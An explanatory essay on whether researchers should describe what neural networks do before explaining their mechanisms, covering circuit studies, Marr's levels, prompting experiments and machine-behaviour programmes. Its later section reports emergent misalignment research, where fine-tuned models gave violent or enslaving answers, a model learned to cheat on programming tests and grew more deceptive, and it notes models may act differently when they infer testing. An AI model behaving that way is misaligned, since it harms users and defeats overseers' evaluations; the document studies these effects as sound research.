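# Whether to describe what neural networks do before explaining how they do it

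## Behaviour, mechanism and what each is meant to explain

Researchers who study neural networks disagree about whether to establish what a network does before explaining how it does it. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023), Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer argue that researchers should begin with *what* models do, and only then attempt "the more complicated *how* and the bottomless question of *why*". Their journal version, published in the *Journal of Social Computing* in June 2025, keeps this position in its conclusion.

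Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, to improve these predictions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by making such predictions one after another. Engineers design the network and write the training procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network gets from a question to an answer, so researchers have to discover them.

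### The basic terms

A *behaviour* is a regularity in a model's outputs that someone can predict from its inputs. Copying is a common example. A model that summarises an article about an unknown person will repeat that person's name, which it can only have taken from the article. Holtzman and colleagues define the idea formally and note that researchers also speak of the "behaviour" of activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. In the debate over whether description or explanation should come first, the word refers to outputs. *Behavioural characterisation* uses only inputs and outputs to establish what a behaviour is, when and how strongly it occurs, and where it stops. The *target behaviour* is the behaviour that a proposed internal explanation has to account for.

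A *mechanism* is the set of parts inside a network, and the causal interactions between them, that produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish his work from methods that highlighted the important pixels in an image. They found four meanings in use, two of which describe a community or a whole field more than a method. The strictest requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output, which excludes testing a model with inputs and outputs alone, or noting that an activation correlates with some kind of text. Many recent papers use the word more loosely, for any inspection of a network's insides. The strict meaning applies here, because explaining a behaviour by its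 mechanism means saying what causes it.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that researchers say carries out one task. Most of the evidence for circuits comes from two interventions. Researchers either remove a component's activity (*ablation*) or replace it with activity from another input (*patching*), then observe how the output changes.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that early probing studies often lacked proper baselines, and that many probes seemed to extract more from random word representations than from trained ones.

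### A circuit study from start to finish

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most detailed early studies of this kind. It examines GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another.

"Interpretability in the Wild" began with the choice of a behaviour. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. The researchers called this task indirect object identification. They chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and because a person can write down a rule that solves it: of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause.

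Next they built prompts by filling fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects, which gave them as many examples as they needed. They made a second set from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

Their main score was the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw number the network assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

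They intervened on the network only at this stage. For each head, they ran an ordinary prompt but replaced the head's activity with its activity on the matching three-name prompt, changing only what the head sent directly to the output. If the score fell sharply, the head had been passing on information about the names that was missing from the three-name prompt. Three heads in the later layers stood out. They attend mostly to the indirect object, and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads. The team then repeated the procedure one step earlier in the network to find heads that influence where the Name Movers attend. They found four that make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect that a name has already occurred.

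The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. To test it, the team ablated the attention heads outside it by setting each to its average activity on the three-name prompts. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's score.

That figure needs some care, and Wang and colleagues say themselves that their account has gaps. When the team removed all the Name Movers, the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 87% of the original score. The experiments left the layers between the attention layers untouched, although the model could not do the task when the team removed all but the first of them.

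Much of this work rests on a description of the behaviour that the team had before it looked inside the model. The choice of task depends on that description, and so do the prompts, because writing a template means judging which changes leave the behaviour the same. Names and places vary, but in every sentence the subject gives something to the other person. The team also had to choose a score. The logit difference compares two names and ignores every other word, and on the team's second score, the probability of the right name, the model averaged 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses the task, puts the same model at roughly 80% accuracy. A stricter rule for a correct answer or different prompts could produce a gap like that, and inspecting attention heads will not settle which figure describes the behaviour best. The patching also depends on a prior description,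 because the three-name prompts are a useful contrast only if the repeated name is what matters.

The team used interventions, on the other hand, to identify the heads and discover the backup heads. They also learned something about the behaviour from the circuit. Having seen that the network relies on detecting a repeated name, they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. One begins with John and Mary going to the store, adds a sentence about Mary having a good day, and ends with John giving some milk to someone the model has to name. With such passages, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. Adding a sentence about John instead of Mary caused no such rise in errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these passages without the circuit, with enough effort. Still, in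 this case the team found one limit of the behaviour after finding the mechanism, and other researchers have since retested the circuit. The team needed a working description of the behaviour to begin, but it did not have to be complete.

### Marr's three levels

"What a network does" can also mean the problem it solves, rather than a regularity in its outputs. Researchers usually separate such questions using levels of description from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four levels, one of which is called "mechanisms". Marr's later version has three, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the procedure that approximates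 that solution and the representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

Marr's example was a cash register. The problem is addition, and the rules of arithmetic explain why the total does not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. A shopper can understand this without knowing how the machine carries digits or whether it uses gears or chips. In the GPT-2 study, the problem is to predict the name that fits. The procedure is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The parts are the weights and activations that make up the attention heads.

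Behaviour is evidence that an account at any of Marr's three levels has to fit, rather than a level itself. For example, any account of GPT-2 small has to fit the fact that it usually outputs the unrepeated name. Ku and colleagues use behavioural evidence at two levels. At the computational level they compare a model's answers with an ideal solution, and at the algorithmic level they infer procedures from its errors, much as psychologists do with people. They place patching at the implementation level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) applies the levels slightly differently, with prompting and mechanistic interpretability meeting at the algorithmic level as two forms of causal intervention. Marr's levels therefore don't by themselves support cataloguing outputs first. If they support any order, it is to begin with the problem, which a researcher can analyse without running the model.

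The levels also help in judging how much a mechanistic account explains. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts explanatory methods in the same way. It calls mechanistic interpretability indispensable, but finds that the existing mechanistic explanations are partial and cover processes simpler than the high-level abilities that interest cognitive scientists.

### Data and phenomena

A single output is rarely the right thing to explain, whatever level the explanation belongs to. The reason comes from a distinction that the philosophers Bogen and Woodward (1988) drew in *Saving the Phenomena* between data, which are the records an experiment produces, and phenomena, which are what theories explain. Their simplest example is the melting point of lead. Repeated thermometer readings of the same sample differ slightly, so the experimenter estimates the melting point from many readings.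 A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why one particular reading came out as it did, since that also depended on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and the attention of the person reading it.

On this account, phenomena have "stable, repeatable characteristics" that different procedures can detect. For example, physicists found weak neutral currents, an effect of one of the fundamental forces, in bubble-chamber photographs at one laboratory and in the discharge patterns of electronic detectors at another. If an effect appears in only one specialised body of data, or its character changes with the method of detection, there is reason to suspect that the method produced it. Woodward later restated the distinction and defended it against critics in *Data and phenomena* (2011).

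A single striking answer from a language model is a datum in this sense. It may depend on the exact wording of the prompt, the random draw that picks each token, the version of the model or the rule used to score it. Holtzman and colleagues discuss a case from image generation. Two researchers reported that DALL-E 2, which turns text into pictures, had a hidden vocabulary of invented words that reliably produced certain kinds of image. Another researcher disputed this. The claim was hard to test because a failed example might refute the whole idea or only one supposed translation. Tools for looking inside the network are also little help until someone knows what triggers the effect and how far it extends.

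Computers complicate the comparison with lead in two ways. First, with the randomness switched off, a model can return the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a thousand identical runs provide little more evidence than one. Researchers learn more by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. Second, no one can record everything that produces a thermometer reading, but researchers with full access to a network can record every number in it while it produces an answer, and can trace what caused that answer. The trace explains a single answer, and it explains a behaviour only if the same causes are at work when the wording changes.

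### Three senses of "first"

The claim that behaviour comes first can mean at least three things, and Holtzman and colleagues have wording for all of them.

One argument for describing behaviour first is that, logically, explaining a behaviour from the parts upwards requires an understanding of which behaviours need explaining. This is hard to deny, but a rough description is enough to identify what needs explaining, and the researcher may revise it soon afterwards.

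Another claim is that researchers should ask what models do before they ask how they do it. This is a rule about the order of research, and it does not follow from the point about logic. Had Wang and colleagues followed it strictly, they would have looked for the limits of the behaviour, including doubled names, before patching any heads. Whether that would have been better is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between behaviours. Holtzman and colleagues take a milder position than their slogan. They accept that bottom-up work can reveal important structure, and say only that the search is much harder without a guide.

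The last claim is about effort. Holtzman and colleagues complain that most work on explaining models looks at activations and that too little describes regularities in outputs. That could be true even if both kinds of work should proceed side by side. It also depends on the state of the field when they wrote, so a few years of intensive behavioural work could make it out of date without affecting the other two claims.

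Researchers disagree about which of these claims to accept. Holtzman and colleagues want a catalogue of behaviours that would guide the search for mechanisms and remain useful when engineers change how they build networks. Some neuroscientists similarly argue that recordings of neurons explain little until someone has carefully described the behaviour. Many researchers who study mechanisms reply that they need not wait for such descriptions, and that studying a network's internals can reveal things nobody had thought to test for. Ku and colleagues see an advantage in starting from the training objective, because people wrote it and understand it better than the network's outputs or internals. Others think researchers have to use descriptions of behaviour and of mechanism to correct each other as the work goes on.

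## The case for describing behaviour first

Holtzman and colleagues begin their case with an imaginary model, the Newformer. An industry laboratory releases it, and it outperforms existing language models on the great majority of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Independent laboratories confirm the results, even on new benchmarks. The design has almost nothing in common with the transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and ChatGPT. It has no attention heads, and some of its parts are non-differentiable, so researchers cannot calculate how a slight change in them would alter the output. The training data are public, but training cost so much that even the laboratory cannot afford to repeat it. Scaled-down copies lack the abilities that make the original interesting.

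Those details rule out most of the familiar ways to study a network. Researchers cannot retrain the Newformer with one ingredient missing or learn about it from a small version. Tools that read attention patterns do not work on it, and the benchmark scores show only that it does better than older models. Anyone can still give the model text and look at what it writes. Holtzman and colleagues suggest starting with questions that carry over from older models. Does the Newformer also repeat phrases more often than its training text does? How many worked examples does it need in a prompt before it performs at its best? When asked to paraphrase a sentence, does it also tend to copy the original word for word?

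They argue that a milder version of this has already happened. Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Researchers had found ways to visualise the gates that control this memory. Transformers have no such gates, so those methods do not apply, and the field moved on before anyone had fully explained how the older models worked. Belinkov and Bisk's 2017 finding that translation systems break down on misspelled words has lasted better, because it concerns outputs and anyone can repeat the test on any model that takes in text.

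Holtzman and colleagues chose the hypothetical Newformer's features to make internal study hard, but it would still have parts and weights. Even if findings about transformers no longer applied, researchers could still use ablation, because removing a part and watching the output requires neither attention heads nor calculus. The thought experiment therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that descriptions of outputs are more likely to remain useful than findings that depend on one design. Even that assumes that the behaviours researchers have named in one generation of models will appear in the next. Holtzman and colleagues predict that they will, because developers train models to imitate things that people do and understand.

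### How a known behaviour guides the search

Their next argument also applies to familiar models. A transformer has too many components, and combinations of components, for anyone to examine them all. Knowing a behaviour helps a researcher decide where to look and what a component might be doing. Suppose transformers score higher than older models at summarising. A researcher who reads the summaries might notice that the transformers get unfamiliar names right, and then ask which parts of the network carry a name from the article to the summary. Researchers observed copying in transformers in 2019. Later research identified attention heads that do the copying, and this led to the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text.

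Holtzman and colleagues compare explaining how neural networks work before describing what they do to doing organic chemistry without any knowledge of biology. It is possible, but the chemist has little idea which of the enormous number of compounds matter.

They also give an example of researchers trying to correct something that may not have been a defect. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. In many models the arrows crowd into a narrow range of directions, which is called anisotropy. Several groups considered this a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggested that it may not limit what the models can express, may be a side effect of the transformer design, and may even help. It is hard to tell whether a pattern in the activations is a defect without identifying outputs that it makes worse.

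Holtzman and colleagues cite BERT, an early transformer, as an example of successful bottom-up work. Researchers found that it had features of the step-by-step pipeline used in older language software. But people had already worked out the steps of that pipeline, so the researchers had some guide to what they might find. Examples like these show that a description of behaviour can save effort, but not how often a search without one fails, and Holtzman and colleagues give no count.

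### What benchmarks leave out

Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarks, of which the field has thousands, don't describe behaviour because they measure how well a model does a task rather than what it does to get its score. For example, copying an unfamiliar name is a behaviour that helps with summarising and other tasks. A summarisation score can rise without showing whether the model has become better at copying.

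Benchmarks rarely reveal new behaviours because somebody has to think of the test first. Researchers found that GPT-2 writes a summary when "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", is added after an article. They noticed this by reading what the model wrote and only afterwards tested it on benchmarks. Someone could have fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on examples of a particular task) for any number of benchmarks without learning that it responds to a cue of this kind. A surprising gap between two similar benchmarks can suggest where to look, but someone still has to read the model's output to find the behaviour.

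A score also does not characterise a behaviour that researchers already know about. SNLI, a well-known benchmark, tests whether systems can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that systems could solve it while seeing only one of the two sentences, so a high score did not prove that a system had compared them. Image captioning systems sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, and standard metrics give these captions higher scores because their phrasing is closer to that of the reference captions. Holtzman and colleagues remark that nobody could work out a bicycle's gears from data about its performance.

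Advocates of describing behaviour first would use behaviours to build better tests. Suppose a new model can hide a secret message in whatever it is writing. A single benchmark would miss most of what matters, since the model might succeed in a poem and fail in a computer program. Researchers would want to combine the behaviour with every task they already test, so ten behaviours and fifty tasks would give five hundred tests. Laboratories would still use benchmarks to compare results.

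Any benchmark can serve as a behavioural experiment if someone deliberately varies its questions and studies how the answers change. The researchers who exposed the problem with SNLI did this by taking the benchmark's own questions and withholding one sentence from each. The complaint about benchmarks therefore applies to a single score averaged over a fixed set of questions.

### Why access to the weights is not enough

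Holtzman and colleagues think that even if every company published all its models, researchers would still struggle to explain how ChatGPT can write a short story from almost any prompt. They think this difficulty has little to do with neural networks. Nobody can explain in detail how a person writes a short story either. A researcher who has every weight still does not know what to look for without an account of what story writing consists of.

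Holtzman and colleagues ask what would count as a satisfying explanation of how a model writes stories. One candidate is that the model stitches together long passages from its training text. Researchers can test this against the outputs, and it is at best partly right, because models memorise a good deal but also produce text that is more than a simple recombination. A better hypothesis would have to account for the range and quality of the stories a model can write, and especially for its mistakes, such as the inability of models at the time to keep a very long story consistent. Holtzman and colleagues also want to avoid a separate explanation for every task, so they look for behaviours that recur across tasks.

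This argument is strongest for broad abilities. The task in the GPT-2 study took one sentence to describe, and the team did not need a general theory of language. Someone interested in stories could start with a similarly narrow question, such as how a model keeps a character's name the same from one page to the next. The lack of a description of story writing is a serious obstacle only for those who want to explain the ability as a whole.

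Holtzman and colleagues say their programme requires open models, whose weights anyone can download. With the weights, a researcher can save the complete state of the model, repeat a run exactly, and alter the network without losing the original. A company's online interface guarantees none of this. The company may replace the model without notice, and companies often quietly correct behaviours they dislike, so publishing a test can change the results of later ones.

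Most of these advantages help people who study the inside of a network at least as much as those who study its behaviour. A biologist who opens up an animal may destroy the behaviour under study, whereas a researcher can ablate part of a language model and restore it a moment later. Researchers therefore lose little by looking inside early, which weakens the case for describing behaviour first.

### Measuring how much a behaviour explains

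Holtzman and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a behaviour explains. They treat a model as a function M that takes an input and a source of randomness and returns an output. A behaviour is a function B that takes the same input and returns a feature of M's output, or the probability of that feature. For an image generator, B might give the chance that the picture contains a dog. For a language model, it might predict whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. B is therefore a *metamodel*, a simpler model that predicts some feature of the larger model's output.

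A behaviour explains more if it removes more uncertainty about the output. The measure of this is *mutual information*:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

H stands for entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. H(M) is the uncertainty about the model's output before anyone consults B, and H(M | B) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both depend on which inputs the model receives and how often.

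In an invented example, a model falls into a repetition loop in 30% of its outputs. Someone who knows only that figure has 0.881 bits of uncertainty about whether the next output will loop (−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7). Half the prompts contain a repeated phrase, and these lead to loops 50% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. The uncertainty is 1 bit for a prompt with a repeated phrase and 0.469 bits for a prompt without one. Checking for the phrase first therefore leaves 0.734 bits of uncertainty on average, a reduction of 0.147 bits per output. The reduction is modest because the rule predicts no better than a coin toss for half the prompts.

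If behaviours are scored by mutual information alone and the model uses no randomness, the behaviour with the highest possible score is the model itself. When B equals M, B predicts every output perfectly, but nobody has learned anything, because the explanation is as complicated as the model it explains. Holtzman and colleagues call this a degenerate behaviour.

To rule it out, they charge each behaviour for its own length. The idea comes from the principle of *minimum description length*, which favours explanations that are short and leave little unexplained. The best behaviour is the one that minimises

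|C(B)| + α H(M | B)

where |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write B down in some code, and α sets how much weight the remaining uncertainty gets. In the simplest reading, α is the number of outputs that someone wants to predict.

If the rule about repeated phrases takes 20 bits to state, including its two probabilities, it saves that many bits after about 137 outputs. Stating the whole model takes far more bits, 1.6 billion for a network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each. With no randomness, the three options for predicting loops compare as follows.

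| What one states | Bits to state it | Uncertainty left per output | Total for 100 outputs | Total for 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 30% average, taken as given | 0 | 0.881 | 88 | 881 |
| The rule about repeated phrases | 20 | 0.734 | 93 | 754 |
| The whole model | 1.6 billion | 0 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |

Stating the rule does not shorten the description of 100 outputs, but for 1,000 outputs it gives the shortest of the three descriptions. The whole model would give a shorter one only after about 2.2 billion outputs.

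The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If only one prompt in ten contains a repeated phrase, and the loop rates stay at 50% and 10%, the gain drops to 0.062 bits and the rule needs 322 outputs to save as many bits as it takes to state, even though the model is the same. Holtzman and colleagues also consider giving every possible input equal weight, which they call the mechanistic distribution because it comes closer to the aim of reverse-engineering the whole network. Nearly all possible inputs are gibberish, so rules that people state in terms of ordinary language may predict very little about them.

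The length of a rule also depends on vocabulary. Twenty bits is enough only if the code already has a short word for "repeated phrase", which is one reason to want an agreed list of behaviours. A rule can score highly without being interesting. Knowing the language of a prompt reveals a great deal about the answer, but that isn't a discovery. The measure also records only association. Prompts with repeated phrases may tend to be long, and their length may cause the loops. Testing this would require pairs of prompts that match in length and subject and differ only in the repetition.

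### Prompting as an experiment

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), Holtzman and Chenhao Tan defend prompting experiments of that kind as a way to study language models. They distinguish this from prompt engineering, where the aim is to find the wording that gets the best results on a particular task, and there is no need to understand why it works. A scientist who uses prompts is trying to discover and confirm regularities, and has to make claims that could turn out false, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

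Holtzman and Tan divide this work into two kinds. *Exploratory prompting* means trying new prompts to find behaviours that nobody has noticed. *Prompting studies* vary the prompts in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis. They illustrate the difference with research on GPT-4. Bubeck and colleagues (2023) explored an early version and reported a range of new abilities, such as hiding messages in stories and writing a small 3D game. McCoy and colleagues (2024) then ran controlled tests and found that some of the impressive abilities were patchy. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A model might decode such a cipher yet struggle to encode text with it. Performance was also much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with others. This pattern, which the researchers found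 without examining the model's internals, suggests that the ability comes from examples in the training text.

Holtzman and Tan also argue that, historically, prompting revealed most of the major abilities of language models, including learning from examples in the prompt and solving problems by writing out the steps, while interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". They are especially critical of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. These are meant to find concepts that nobody knew were there, but Holtzman and Tan cite several studies that found the tools unreliable. However, far more people prompt models than study their internals, so the number of discoveries is a poor guide to the value of each method.

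Holtzman and Tan also reply to the main objections. One is that prompts are brittle, because a trivial change in wording can alter the answer. They see this as useful information, since a model with little context picks up on small cues, and an experimenter can find out which ones. Another objection is that someone who tries enough prompts will eventually get the result they want. Holtzman and Tan answer that a model needs some prompt to do anything, and that if a better prompt gives a better result, the model with that prompt really has the ability.

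Their answer works for claims about what a model *can* do, where one success under fair conditions is enough, but not for claims about what a model *tends* to do. If a researcher tries fifty prompts and reports only the three that made the model lie, readers learn little about how often it lies in ordinary use. Most claims about behaviour, as opposed to ability, concern tendencies, so the researcher has to choose the prompts before seeing the answers, or report all of them.

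Holtzman and Tan hope that prompting will reveal orderly anomalies, and that mechanistic interpretability will make these precise and suggest new places to look. They do not want prompting to replace internal study. The two kinds of work would alternate, and researchers could start studying a model's internals without a complete catalogue of its behaviours.

### Two wider programmes

Other researchers want a science of machine behaviour for reasons less related to interpretability. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Machine behaviour* (2019), called for researchers to study trading programs, credit-scoring systems and driverless cars much as biologists study animals, with randomised experiments and observation where the systems operate. Companies keep much of their code and data secret, so outsiders often see only inputs and outputs. Even someone with the code may be unable to predict what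 a system will do, because its behaviour also depends on its surroundings and on other systems. Like Holtzman and colleagues, Rahwan and colleagues find benchmarks too narrow, because engineers design them to improve performance.

Rahwan and colleagues organise the field with four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour. For repetition loops, the questions would be what inside the model produces them (mechanism), how the model acquired them in training (development), what makes them persist, such as their effect on users or companies (function), and which earlier design choices they come from (evolution). Mechanism is thus part of the study of behaviour, and they present the four questions as complementary, with no fixed order.

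*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) draws more on economics. Researchers give a model choices from standard experiments, such as how much of a sum of money to share or whether to cooperate with a partner. They use its choices to estimate the goal it acts *as if* it were pursuing. Economists similarly infer a shopper's preferences from purchases, without claiming to describe what happens in the shopper's head. The estimate of the model's goal is a metamodel in Holtzman and colleagues' sense, because it predicts choices in new situations and researchers can check the predictions.

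*AI Behavioral Science* also proposes reporting standards. A study should report how many answers it collected and how they were distributed, since one answer is only one sample from that distribution. It should show how much the result changes when the question is paraphrased or reformatted. It should identify the exact model and the date, because companies change their models. The paper adds that models may behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

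The main argument for describing behaviour first is that outsiders can study a closed commercial model only through its outputs. *AI Behavioral Science* says that the behavioural approach is not needed for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose behaviour follows from a design that people can inspect. The argument therefore applies to a regulator or an academic who cannot see inside the model, but much less to the company's own engineers or to anyone who works with open models. *AI Behavioral Science* itself recommends repeating studies on open models, where researchers can combine behavioural tests with tools for looking inside.

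### Emergent misalignment

One difficulty *AI Behavioral Science* lists is that the same model may have several quite different patterns of behaviour. Its example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment is also a good test of the argument for describing behaviour first, because researchers discovered it before they had any explanation for it.

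Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published their article in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the article, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, it might reply that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

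Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4o doesn't show whether the security flaws caused the change or whether any fine-tuning on code would have done so. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning some copies of GPT-4o on correct answers and others on incorrect answers to the same kinds of request. They covered code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. They asked each model 44 questions from Betley and colleagues and had another model grade the answers, counting as misaligned only those that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The models trained on incorrect answers became misaligned in every subject, and those trained on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice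 about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The OpenAI team learned more about when the effect occurs by examining only the models' outputs. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so fine-tuning was not simply undoing that training. The effect also appeared when the team rewarded a model for producing bad answers instead of giving it bad answers to imitate. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

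Those results rule out four possible causes: fine-tuning in general, the loss of safety training, the wording of particular bad answers, and anything specific to code. Some outputs also gave a clue to the cause. Models that write out their reasoning before replying sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona", and did so far more often after training that rewarded bad advice.

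The team then examined GPT-4o's activity with a sparse autoencoder that had learned about 2.1 million features. They ran the evaluation questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They tested each by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten features stood out because adding them to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them from misaligned models made those models behave better. The most powerful feature, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire.

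Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them unpleasant, from its original training text. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give such answers, along with those characters' other traits. They call this explanation plausible and say that tracing circuits may be necessary to show how the features interact. According to the OpenAI team's summary, Turner, Soligo and their colleagues reached compatible results in two 2025 papers. They produced the effect in much smaller models and found a single direction in a model's activity that controlled it. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it improved misaligned models.

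Work in 2026 both supports and complicates this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. By steering single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models nearly to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that misalignment varies across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. An average such as 20% hides this variation, which a good behavioural description would have to include.

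*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether researchers had established what the behaviour was at all. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to small properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but mostly because of differences in answer length. With length matched, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. The OpenAI team had also reported a quick cure, with a little over a hundred examples of secure code removing almost all the misalignment. The two studies used different training set-ups, so the length effect may not apply to GPT-4o, but researchers should check for it before trying to explain the quick cure. *An Emergent Mirage* also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI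 team's results.

The behavioural work contributed a lot to the internal explanations. The OpenAI team's method starts from a known behaviour, prompts that bring it out and a way to score the answers. The team needed all three to tell which of the 1,000 features mattered. They say the case was comparatively easy because someone had already found the behaviour, a model could grade it, and the questions were ready to use.

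The evaluation questions mattered less for finding the features. When the team looked only at activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. A researcher who knew nothing about emergent misalignment might have noticed them there and become suspicious. The team did not test whether such a researcher, without a score to measure the effect, could then have worked out which features affect behaviour.

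Looking inside the models also improved the description of their behaviour. The team had started with a single misalignment score. Finding several features prompted them to test for several kinds of misconduct separately, and they found that the mixture depended on the training data. For example, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, and a feature linked to sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. This is a good result for the autoencoders that Holtzman and Tan distrust, though the comparison of that feature's activity used only one training run per dataset.

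The toxic persona feature also became more active in some models that had passed the behavioural test. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero too. On other tests, the GPT-4o model was more deceptive than a comparison model that had not learned to cheat, so in that case the feature's activity corresponded to a real change in behaviour that the original questions had not detected. For the models with 5% bad data, the increase may be an early warning, or it may be only a trace of the bad examples that doesn't affect behaviour.

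## The neuroscience argument and its use on language models

The OpenAI team steered GPT-4o and showed that certain features can cause misalignment. Neuroscientists run comparable experiments on animals. With optogenetics, for instance, they make chosen brain cells sensitive to light, switch them on or off, and watch what the animal does. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer et al., 2017) argues that such interventions test what causes a behaviour, but that knowing a cause is different from understanding how the brain produces the behaviour. For example, switching on a group of cells may reliably make a mouse run, but this would teach an engineer little about how to build a running robot.

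They say that to gain that understanding, researchers should first break the behaviour down into its component processes by analysing the task and testing how the animal performs it. They complain that many papers omit this step and fill the gap with phrases such as "is involved in" or "underlies", which only restate the causal result.

Krakauer and colleagues take their order of work from Marr's levels, starting with the problem, moving to the procedure and ending with the physical parts. Behavioural work, in their sense, therefore includes analysing the problem the animal has to solve. Holtzman and colleagues' catalogue of regularities in outputs would be only part of that work.

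### Feathers, mirror neurons and electric fish

Marr wrote that nobody could understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers. Krakauer and colleagues add that once people know that birds fly by flapping their wings, they can ask what feathers contribute, but that someone who had only an ostrich feather would probably never guess that flight exists. The example is a persuasive argument against studying the parts alone. It is a weaker argument against a researcher who knows that birds fly, has only a rough idea of how they flap, and studies feathers anyway.

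Their second example is mirror neurons, which are cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements. These cells fire when the monkey performs an action with a goal, and also when it watches another individual do so. Many researchers inferred that the cells allow the monkey to understand what the other intends. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments used behaviour only to make the cells fire. Nobody had tested independently whether the monkey understood anything, and they add that evidence from human patients does not support the idea. A claim that an animal understands something needs evidence from the whole animal's behaviour. That evidence could come after the discovery of the cells, but researchers were wrong to draw the conclusion without it.

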